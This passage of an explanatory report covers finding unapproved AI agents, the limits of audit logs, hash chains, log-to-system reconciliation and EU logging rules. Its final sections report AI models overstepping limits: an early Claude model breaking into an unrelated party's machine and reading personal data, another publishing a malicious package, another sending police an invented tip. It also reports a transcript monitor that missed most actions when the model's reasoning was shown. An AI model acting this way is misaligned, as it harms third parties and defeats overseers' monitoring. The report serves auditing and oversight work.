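The formula gives the right answer for each kind of agent (210 × 200 / 168 = 250, and 90 × 40 / 12 = 300), but for the whole company it gives 400, which is 150 too low. Estimating each kind separately is therefore better when the lists contain enough detail, but it doesn't account for agents that neither method can find. Another 100 agents running on home computers with employees' own passwords would change only the true total in the table.

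The estimate can also be too high. If the scan mostly finds agents on laptops and the grant review mostly finds hosted ones, the overlap will be small even when both methods work well. Matching is also harder if one list contains laptop names and the other application names. If the analyst fails to match 20 of the 180 shared agents, the estimate rises to 450. False positives can also inflate the estimate, so someone should check a sample of each list before doing the calculation.

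The two lists must also come from different evidence. Okta currently gets its endpoint inventory from CrowdStrike, so that inventory would overlap almost perfectly with a CrowdStrike scan, and the estimated number of missing agents would be close to zero.

### Evidence from companies that sell discovery

CrowdStrike reports that one customer had 150 agents in its inventory, but its consultants found over 500. At another customer, which had not approved any agent development, the consultants found over 70 active agents. CrowdStrike says its consultants have "yet to encounter an organization with an accurate inventory" of AI tools and services.

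CrowdStrike gives these cases in an announcement of a discovery service, without naming the customers, defining an agent or explaining how it counted. The gap in the first case could partly reflect different units. If the customer listed each approved product once and CrowdStrike counted every installation, both numbers could be correct. Different units are less likely to explain the second case, because even one real agent contradicts the customer's belief that it had none. But companies that hire consultants to look for hidden AI probably have more of it than most, so neither case shows what is typical.

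The most widely available survey figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, so at least half gave both answers. The Alliance treats this as misplaced confidence, which is a reasonable reading for the 41% who had made such discoveries several times. But a team that looks carefully will also find unknown agents, and may then have good reason to feel confident. The headline claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents also goes beyond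 the survey answers, because the respondents had already found the agents they reported.

Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms with custom tools and assistants (47%). A scan for named desktop products would probably miss many of these agents.

The survey also found that 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by the security vendor Zenity, 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent. Differences in wording and samples may account for some of the gap. Neither figure shows how many incidents involved agents missing from an inventory.

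Evidence from people with nothing to sell is thinner and less direct. Canale and Soulis tested their free detector on a single workstation and say that only a field study could measure how common unapproved agents are. They also cite a 2019 review by Klotz, Kopper and colleagues of 107 studies on shadow IT, the technology that staff use without the IT department's approval. The review concluded that IT chiefs vastly underestimate shadow IT. For AI tools in general, Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. Companies probably underestimate their use of agents too, but these studies don't show whether a typical company misses 10% of its agents or 70%.

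### Why a sandbox console is not an inventory

The console that manages a company's agent sandboxes lists only the sandboxes it created, so it can't serve as an inventory of all the company's agents. OpenShell's gateway, for instance, would probably have no record of an agent that a developer started from her ordinary terminal. The console can therefore report that every agent it manages is in a sandbox even when other agents are running outside one.

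The number of sandboxes may also differ from the number of agents, since one sandbox may contain three agents and another may be empty because its agent finished last week. The console's list is still useful alongside an endpoint scan, because any agent in the scan that matches no sandbox needs investigation.

### How inventories go out of date

Suppose the hypothetical company retires 5% of its agents each month and starts the same number of new ones. Without updates, its inventory will still list 360 agents after six months, but only about 265 of them will be running, and coverage will have fallen from 90% to 66%. Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner recommends tools that can discover all agents at any time, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*.

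Retired agents are also a security risk if their credentials still work. In the Token Security survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), also from the Cloud Security Alliance, points out that an agent that was never formally registered is unlikely to be formally retired.

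The catalogues behind the scans also change. On 1 May, Microsoft (2026) announced that its discovery of local agents would start with OpenClaw and soon add Claude Code and others. By June, the documentation listed both OpenClaw and Claude Code. A company's count could have jumped between those dates without anyone starting a new agent. Microsoft's inventory table also keeps older snapshots, so analysts have to select the latest entry for each agent to avoid counting it several times.

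Agents can also create more agents. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved scripts, automations and MCP servers in a company, *X*, from one month to the next:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

*A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is the number of new items each of them creates with it per month. The company retires a share δ of the items each month. A share φ of the items are themselves agents, and each of these creates σ further items per month. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially even when no more employees take up agents. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, raising the monthly retirement rate from 5% to 15% stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten items per employee. They know of no measurement of σ, so the model can't predict whether exponential growth will happen at any real company. But it shows that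 a company may have to keep finding and retiring items just to hold the total steady.

### The privacy cost of wider monitoring

Most ways of finding more agents involve collecting more information about employees. TLS inspection decrypts their web traffic, which can include private messages unless the company exempts those sites. CrowdStrike's discovery service collects prompts and responses, so it may capture an employee's questions to a chatbot about an illness or a dispute with her manager.

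Leaving traffic encrypted only partly solves the problem. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) shows that the size and timing of encrypted packets carry information about the model and the category of the prompt. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could identify which agents a person uses and infer sensitive facts about her from that pattern. Both papers are about attackers, but a company's own network team has access to the same traffic.

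Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect less data by not reading prompts or file contents and by recording only that a key exists, not the key itself. They acknowledge that hourly results for each user still form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. A company can reduce this exposure by deleting old results and limiting who may search them, but it then has less material for investigating an incident.

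The law may also limit such monitoring. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for it and may collect only the data that the purpose requires. Canale and Soulis argue that employees' consent is a poor basis, because employees can rarely refuse freely, and that a company should expect to carry out a formal impact assessment. In France, employers must tell staff about a monitoring tool before using it, and those with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council.

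According to Microsoft's guidance, its endpoint scans run without notifying users. Canale and Soulis's detector shows a notice to anyone with an unapproved agent and asks them to acknowledge it. This is more open with employees and may persuade some to register or remove the agent. But the notice returns every hour while the agent remains, and Canale and Soulis worry that people will tire of it.

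None of these methods will find an agent on an employee's home computer unless the company monitors that computer. However, logs from the company's services may show its credentials being used from an unfamiliar device.

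## What audit trails leave out

A company can know about an agent, sandbox it and log its work, and still be unable to work out what went wrong. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send a customer a renewal offer. The agent looks up records, drafts an email and sends it from her account. The next day, the customer complains that the email contained another customer's prices. The company has to find out what the agent sent, whether that broke a rule, and who was responsible.

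In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a similar case to work out what a record must contain for anyone to answer these questions. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. They argue that no agent system can be accountable, however well its sandbox works, unless it is auditable, meaning that it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this.

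### Five conditions for a verdict

An audit should end in a verdict, which Nian and colleagues write as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is either "comply" or "violate", *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each depends on a different condition, and any one can fail while the other four hold.

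| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | How it could fail for the renewal email |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log contains "email sent" but not the text |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened before and around the action | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rules | No record shows whether anyone approved the email |
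| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | The log lists the manager but no agent |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is unaltered | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

A log can describe every successful action perfectly and still lack lifecycle coverage, so the gap is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent queries a database and drafts an email, a policy check blocks the draft, the agent changes the wording, and a person approves the second version, which is then sent. If the log records only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't distinguish this email from an ordinary one that was never reworded to get past the check.

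Nian and colleagues measure this condition by the share of the run's phases that the record covers, and by how much of the run the missing phases contain. They acknowledge that when a log has no approval phase, their measure doesn't show whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases.

Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, because an auditor can't rely on even a complete record if someone may have rewritten it. The paper grades integrity from no protection, through append-only and hash-linked logs, to signed logs. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because the signature can't rule out changes made before the log was signed.

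The paper argues for its five conditions from the structure of the verdict. It does not prove the list, and it concedes that future kinds of agents may need a sixth condition. It treats privacy as a limit on how a company may collect evidence, not as a separate condition.

### Missing events and missing fields

Nian and colleagues use two measures of action recoverability. Action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for each action that appears.

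action coverage rate = relevant actions recorded / all relevant actions

record fidelity = average of (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields), over the recorded actions

Relevant actions are those a policy might apply to, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations to other agents. The necessary fields are the fewest needed to reconstruct an action's external effect. For an email, they might be the sender, recipient, text, attachments and time.

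If the assistant sends 20 emails and 18 appear in the log, the action coverage rate is 90%. If 12 of those entries have all five fields and the other six have only the time, record fidelity is (12 × 1 + 6 × 0.2) / 18, or about 73%.

Record fidelity and the action coverage rate can each mislead when reported alone. Record fidelity is an average over recorded actions only, so a company can raise it by recording less. If an engineer tidied the log by deleting the six thin entries, record fidelity would rise to 100%, but the action coverage rate would fall to 60%.

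An average can also stay high when one field is missing from every entry. If all 20 emails are in the log but every entry lacks the recipient, record fidelity is 80%. Audit completeness, a stricter measure from Tripathi and colleagues, would be zero because it counts an event only if it has every required field. Zero is the more useful score when investigating a complaint about who received which prices.

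### Why one absent field can make a rule uncheckable

Suppose a company requires a person to approve any email containing prices before an agent sends it. To check this rule, an auditor needs the text of the email, the time the agent sent it, and a timestamped record of the approval. If the company's software doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, even if the software logs the full text of every email, every database query and every word the model produces.

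Nian and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. Let *π* be a rule and *F*(*π*) the fields needed to check it. Let *S*(*π*) be the steps of the run whose records could help, here the sending and the approval, and let *R*(*s*) be the fields recorded about a step *s*. Then

if some field *f* in *F*(*π*) is in none of the sets *R*(*s*), for *s* in *S*(*π*), the result for *π* is ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the rule can't be decided from the record. The proof is that deciding the rule requires the combined records to include everything in *F*(*π*), and if *f* is missing from each step's record, it is also missing from the combined records.

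This "is not a deep result", in the paper's own words, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. Still, if three of a company's ten rules depend on approvals, leaving the approval field out of the log means that at most 70% of the rules can be checked, whatever else the company logs. A company should therefore write its rules before it chooses its log fields. Many instead accept whatever fields their software records by default.

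A log can have a field for approvals and still not show whether someone approved every email. For example, a record of Monday's approvals doesn't settle whether anyone approved Tuesday's emails. A missing approval field matters less when the rule is conditional. If only emails that contain prices need approval, an auditor can clear an email without prices by reading its text.

All of this applies to rules that a program can check mechanically. A rule such as "The agent should not reveal anything that could identify a customer" takes judgement to apply, even with a perfect record. The paper leaves such rules as an open problem.

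### From the manager to the mail service

Attribution fails most often when several parties handle one request. Suppose the assistant passes the renewal offer to a second agent, which writes customer emails in the company's style. The second agent then sends the email through an MCP server that connects to an outside mail service.

Months earlier, the manager approved an OAuth grant that lets the assistant send mail for her. When the task runs, the assistant's software uses the grant to obtain an access token and passes it to the mail tool, which attaches it to the request. The mail service checks that the token is valid, looks up whose account it belongs to, and sends the email. Each party may log its own part correctly:

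| Party | Plausible log entry | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | The manager consented in March; the assistant obtained a token at 14:02 | Which email the token was for |
| Assistant's harness | The manager's request, and its handover to the writing agent | What the writing agent did beyond its reply |
| Writing agent's harness | The draft, and the call to the mail tool | The person who started the task |
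| Mail tool | A request to send, with its text, and a success message | The manager's request and the assistant's part |
| Mail service | The manager's account sent an email at 14:02 | Both agents |

As with the code pushed under the developer's name, the mail service's log entry doesn't show whether the agent or the manager sent the email. The service worked correctly, since the token represented the manager's permission and the service had no other identity to record. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes the same effect when an agent uses a person's stored token to read sales data from Salesforce. Some services also record which application presented the token, which helps unless the manager sends her own emails through the same application.

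Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who began it. Here the chain is the mail tool, the writing agent, the assistant and the manager. They count an action as fully attributed only if the record contains every link, and measure partial success by how far back from the tool an auditor can trace the action. The mail service's entry contains only the tool's end of the chain, so it scores zero even though it includes a name. The low score is reasonable because either agent could have introduced the wrong prices into the offer the manager asked for.

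Auth0 recommends giving each run an identifier and including it in every log, from the approval through the call to the outside service. An investigator could then use the identifier to join the five entries in the table, instead of guessing from their timestamps. Inside one company, this mostly takes engineering discipline. But an outside service may have nowhere to store the identifier.

Auth0 also sells two products for this purpose. One stores users' tokens centrally and logs each time an agent retrieves one. Auth0 acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A retrieval entry shows only that the agent could have acted. If the token stays valid for an hour, the agent may send 50 emails after a single retrieval. The other product sends a request to the user's phone before a sensitive action and logs whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire. That log would supply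 the field that the company's approval rule needs. Auth0 suggests reserving these requests for actions like exporting customer data or sending money, which is sensible because people quickly stop reading approval prompts.

### How strong the evidence in *Auditable Agents* is

Nian and colleagues ran their own code scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

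The scan found possible security flaws in source code but didn't measure what any project logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system must be secure to be auditable, because one with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records. But security and logging are only loosely related, since a project could log every use of a dangerous shell tool, or have flawless code and keep no log.

The count of 617 may also be inflated. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on the assistant OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of these reflected deliberate features of OpenClaw's plugin system, so the false-positive rate may not carry over to the six projects. Still, the result makes the paper's description of 617 as a "lower bound" hard to accept.

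The evidence that good logging adds little delay is stronger. Aegis, another tool from the same group, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the call. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay.

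False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but it also stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 480 actions a day at the hypothetical company whose 400 agents take 40,000 actions daily, if every action were a tool call. Like any gate on tool calls, Aegis would also miss the 300 file writes in the earlier test run. And it records what called the tool better than it records the chain of delegation behind the call, so the renewal email would still be only partly attributed.

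Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor can recover authorship from the text alone when logs are missing. Their method slightly biases each agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage of a shared document. With four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. On a separate agent-level measure, with all identifying information removed, it scored between 22% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for the comparison methods.

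This recovery works only if the company had already built the pattern into its agents. It could show that the writing agent, not the assistant, wrote the paragraph with the wrong prices, but not whether anyone approved the email. Nian and colleagues tested recovery from accidental damage to the records, but not against an attacker who rewrites the text to remove the pattern.

All three tools come from the group that wrote the paper, and nobody has yet combined them in a full audit of one working system. The paper also examines only open-source projects, and commercial products could have better logs.

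### Records that exist but don't answer the question

A hurried reviewer may check only that a log exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how badly this can go wrong, using 64 invented cases that each contain one decision by an agent and a set of records about it. The records come in eight kinds, including workflow graphs, signed delegation tokens and tool firewall logs. For each kind, one case has complete records and seven have damaged ones. The damaged records may lack the policy, the delegation or the model version, disagree about who acted, or show only the final action.

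A case counts as sufficient only if its records establish everything needed to answer the question about it, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Only the eight undamaged cases meet this standard. Solozobov then applied five simple checks and his own more detailed scorer.

| Check | Cases accepted as sufficient | Accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 (75% of all cases) |
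| A record has a valid format | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard types of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The records pass a validator for their kind | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer | 8 | 0 |

The percentages follow from how Solozobov built the cases. A trace survives six of the seven types of damage, so a check that looks only for a trace accepts all 48 of those cases. With a different mix of damage, the figure could be 30% or 90%. It doesn't estimate how often real audit logs fall short, and he doesn't claim that it does.

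The three weakest checks accepted every case with missing delegation records, missing policy records, or conflicting identities. The same kinds of information go missing in the renewal email, where every party has a log, but no log contains the whole chain.

The scorer avoided false acceptance partly by being cautious. It correctly classified only 56% of the individual properties, so it often flagged a record as insufficient without identifying what was wrong with it. Two of the simple checks did as well as the scorer at accepting and rejecting whole cases. Solozobov alone designed both the benchmark and the scorer, and set the correct answers by fixed rules instead of asking auditors. Auditors might disagree with some of those rules, particularly where evidence is partial.

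### What Anthropic's logs include

The logs that an organisation's auditors would search also omit the activity of some agent products. Until recently, one example was Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which compliance staff use to retrieve records. It told organisations that need audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

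That exclusion no longer holds. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that the API would return transcripts from both products, including prompts, responses and tool calls. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the change for Claude Code sessions on developers' machines to 11 August. As of autumn 2026, an organisation's access to a transcript depends on the organisation's plan, the user's account and how the user connects to the model.

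| Session | Transcript in the Compliance API? |
|---|---|
| Cowork on an Enterprise plan | Yes, if the organisation has turned the service on |
| Cowork on a Team plan | No, but the organisation can export monitoring events |
| Claude Code in a terminal, with an Enterprise account | Yes, if the organisation has turned the service on |
| Claude Code with a personal account | No |
| Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | No, according to the August announcement |
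| An agent that a company builds on Anthropic's developer platform | No, only administrative events and events such as file downloads |

Anthropic captures transcripts from members' own machines only while the Compliance API is on, so an organisation that turns it on after an incident can't get that session's transcript. Only the organisation's Primary Owner can turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Team customers can instead send Cowork events to their own monitoring tools through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. These events include tool calls, file access and approvals, but Anthropic warns that they don't replace audit logging.

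Anthropic's *Local*, a reference page for developers, defines a local session as one in which the user was signed in with an organisation account, so the personal accounts that Cyberhaven often found are a problem for audits as well as for central settings. Sessions that run through a cloud provider leave less of a gap because the company can look for records there, but an auditor has to know that these sessions exist.

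A search of recorded sessions may miss some. Anthropic's *List remote sessions* explains that filtering Cowork's cloud sessions by user returns only the sessions that user owns, not those owned by an agent. An investigator who filters for a sales manager's sessions would therefore miss an agent-owned session, even if it contained the email the investigator needed.

The records also differ in how much they contain. Anthropic's exportable audit log for organisations lists chats and projects by identifier, without titles or content, so it can have a high action coverage rate and low record fidelity. Transcripts contain much more, but those from cloud sessions omit the model's reasoning and any images. Hyrax adds that none of these logs can show whether someone properly granted an agent the access it used. Although the source is a company blog, the claim is correct, because the grant happens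 in another system.

Anthropic documented these exclusions, so a careful customer can plan around them. Undocumented faults are harder to plan for. In 2025, for example, a defect in Microsoft's Copilot let it read files without creating the expected audit entry.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that repairs billing software or sends renewal offers normally would not qualify, but the same model in the same harness could qualify if a company used it to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, which are uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A separate group of high-risk systems consists of AI in products regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

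Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The Act specifies minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

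Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs controlled by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates.

This year the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products in Annex I. Solozobov also gives the new dates.

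The requirements leave much of the renewal email's problem unsolved, even for a high-risk agent. The three articles don't mention delegation between agents or require a field for approvals. A deployer only has to keep logs "under its control", so when several companies handle one request, it must keep its own harness's logs but needn't obtain the outside mail service's. A company could therefore keep every log the Act requires for six months and still have no record that connects an action to the agent behind it.

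### A proposed log format

The Act doesn't prescribe a format for agents' logs either. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The task force has not adopted it as a standard. Its only author works at the company CyberSecAI, and it will expire on 19 February 2027 unless he renews or replaces it. The draft's legal summary needs checking, because the latest version still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU duties and places the six-month minimum in Article 12.

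Each record in the format would contain the agent's identity and version, the session, the time, the type of action, the outcome and a link to the previous record. Another field would show whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added this field because a log written afterwards can show what happened but can't prove that a policy check took place beforehand. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email. A second record with the result should follow the action.

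In the draft, Sharif also recommends that a separate gateway or monitor write the log for agents with a verified identity, because an agent that records its own actions could omit or alter some of them. The draft handles handovers between agents well, since the assistant's record must identify the recipient when it delegates to the writing agent.

For privacy, the format stores hashes of inputs and outputs and prohibits storing the data itself. An auditor couldn't read the prices or the recipient from the hash of the data sent to the mail tool, but one who had an exact copy of that data could confirm that it matched the record. A company that wants to keep the content has to store it in a separate system, so the accuracy of its audit trail also depends on that system.

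None of the draft's mandatory or optional fields identifies the person an agent acts for. The draft has a field for a human who overrides an agent, but not for the manager who asked for the renewal offer. By Proposition 1, auditors could not check a rule such as "only sales staff may have agents email customers" from the standard fields alone. The format allows companies to add the user's identity to a record's details, but without an agreed field, each might do so differently, and auditors would again have to interpret every company's logs separately.

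## How to tell whether a log is complete

Sharif's proposed format links each record to the one before it, so that an auditor can detect later changes. But an unaltered log can still lack the event the auditor is looking for. Suppose an agent at the company with the billing program wrongly cancels a customer's invoice in June, and nobody finds out until September. There are four main ways this could happen:

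| Failure | What happened to the record | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The agent's software wrote no entry | The database's own history of changes |
| Altered | Someone edited or deleted the entry | A hash chain |
| Left out of the review | The entry exists, but nobody searched that part of the log | A count of runs from outside the review |
| Reviewed too late | A reviewer first read the entry in September | The dates of the event, the discovery and the notice |

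A single setting can stop events from being recorded, as happened in the case covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting, meant for internal tests, stopped the filters from blocking dangerous messages and from logging which ones they would have flagged. Anthropic couldn't use the filters' log to look for misuse, but it had kept the conversations and could search those instead. It found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

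### How a hash chain works

Changing one character of a text gives a completely different hash, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's fingerprint from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i* in a standard layout, ∥ joins two pieces of text end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The table shows three records with invented four-character fingerprints, though real fingerprints are much longer.

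| Record | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 opened invoice 1041 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:03 cancelled invoice 1041 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 14:05 sent daily summary | 7be2 | 19d0 |

If someone changes "cancelled" to "viewed" in record 2, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets, say, c930 instead of 7be2. If the editor also replaces the stored fingerprint with c930, record 3's fingerprint no longer matches, because the software calculated 19d0 from 7be2. Deleting record 2 breaks the chain in the same way. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every fingerprint from record 2 onwards.

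Anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and quickly recompute the chain of fingerprints, since the formula is public. So the chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint. If the company sends the latest one to an outside party every hour, an editor can rewrite at most the last hour without detection. The outside copy also reveals deletions from the end of the log, which otherwise leave a shorter chain with no broken links.

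Suppose the agent also cancelled invoice 1052 at 14:04, through a script that bypassed the logging. The software still links record 3 to record 2, and every fingerprint is correct. Numbering the records wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software assigns a number only when it writes a record. The auditor can establish that nobody has changed these three records, but the chain contains no information about the cancellation.

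### Comparing the log with the affected system

To find a missing entry, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. In reconciliation, the auditor compares the logged actions with the changes to the system the agent acted on, much as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statement.

Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, gives an exact version. Let *D* be the list of real changes and *S* the list of actions that the log records as successful. Each item consists of a kind of action and its target, such as "cancel, invoice 1041", and repeated items count separately. The two lists should be identical, and Metere names four ways they can differ:

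- **Gate bypass:** a change has no log entry.
- **Audit forgery:** a log entry has no matching change.
- **Silent failure:** an action partly took effect, but the log records it as failed. Failed actions aren't in *S*, so this at first looks like a bypass.
- **Wrong target:** the log lists one target, but the change happened to another.

Suppose the billing database's history lists ten invoices changed from the agent's account on Tuesday, but the agent's log contains only eight successful changes. A program matches those eight to the database history, which leaves the changes to invoices 1047 and 1052. The log therefore covers 80% of the day's changes, which the auditor couldn't have calculated from the log alone. The auditor then checks the log for failed attempts to change the two invoices. If it has one for invoice 1047, that attempt probably took effect after all. If it has nothing for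 invoice 1052, either the agent changed it by a route that isn't logged or someone else used the agent's account.

On Wednesday, the log records a successful cancellation of invoice 1060, but the database shows no change. Someone may have forged the entry, or the software may have written "success" before the database rejected the request. Reconciliation finds the mismatch, but a person still has to work out which of these happened.

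The log and the database need to be compared item by item, because their totals can match even when the log is wrong. Both may have ten changes on Thursday, for example, but the log lists invoice 1015 where the database lists 1051. The items can also all match when the agent has made a mistake, because Metere's method ignores the order, timing and content of actions. If an agent reduces an invoice by $1,000 instead of $10, the same item still appears in both lists. A company could add the amount to the comparison if both systems record it.

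In Metere's main test, his own software, enclawed-oss, caught every bad case in all four categories, while OpenClaw, the assistant it is based on, caught none. But he generated the test cases from patterns that his software's filters look for, and only the forgery test used reconciliation. In the other three, the software scanned chat messages for suspicious text, such as passwords or commands to ignore instructions. In the forgery test, it flagged all 200 forged entries, but the test program also supplied the list of real changes, so the result doesn't show how well reconciliation would work on a live database. The main test also didn't check whether reconciliation finds an unlogged change. It should, given two accurate lists, because comparing them is simple, but getting those lists is harder.

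### What reconciliation needs

According to Metere, the method needs a log with the kind and target of each approved action, a list of the changes that actually happened, described in the same terms, and a program that compares the two. The list of changes is usually the hardest part. One command can change 300 rows of a database, so the log and the list have to use the same unit. If the agent works through an employee's account, the employee's own changes will look like unlogged actions by the agent. The agent also must not be able to edit the list.

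Databases, code repositories, mail servers and payment services can often supply a suitable history. Some activity leaves no independent record:

- Copying a customer list changes nothing, so the theft never appears in *D*. Metere explicitly excludes such cases. A database can log what people read as well as what they change, but this produces far more data.
- Files that an agent edits inside a temporary container may disappear with the container.
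- When an agent acts on another company's website, the independent record belongs to that company, which may not have looked at it. In July, neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed its models' intrusions.

An administrator who makes an improper change and writes a matching log entry will also pass the comparison. Metere leaves that problem to other controls, such as dividing duties between people.

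### The incident that Anthropic's first review missed

In Anthropic's search for intrusions by its own models, the first review didn't include the record of one incident, although that record existed and was unaltered.

Anthropic began reviewing the 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified the three incidents in Irregular's environment by the next day. It dated the earliest incident to April in its report of 30 July.

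Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) corrected this account. Anthropic had many transcripts to review and wanted to disclose quickly, so it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look for the relevant records. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

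In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was also doing one of Irregular's hacking exercises. It accidentally created a conflict between two network addresses, which made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. The model then found a machine belonging to an unrelated third party and used a password from a file there to get administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

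The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. But Anthropic had already been wrong about which environments were connected, so this selection could easily have left out relevant runs. BTW Media cautions that 141,006 is the scope of a review, not a denominator for a failure rate. The missed transcripts are another reason not to calculate a rate from it, since the counts of relevant runs and incidents were both incomplete.

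Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training records and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

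The wider search is much better evidence, because it depended less on anyone's belief about which environments were open. It also found all four known incidents, but that is a small test. A search that detects each incident with a probability of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so this result doesn't rule out a search that misses half of all incidents. The test is also limited because Anthropic knew about these four incidents when it designed the search.

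In October, Anthropic disclosed further improper actions on real websites, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police through a web form. Anthropic considers the impact of these cases limited, so its September statement, which had a severity limit, may still be correct. It is unclear whether Anthropic found the police tip in its September search and judged it minor, or never searched that run.

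A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by what it reads, so more information in a log doesn't always make a review more sensitive. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a different system from the one used in the September search, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. In one of them, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the incident involving the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't commented on the harm.

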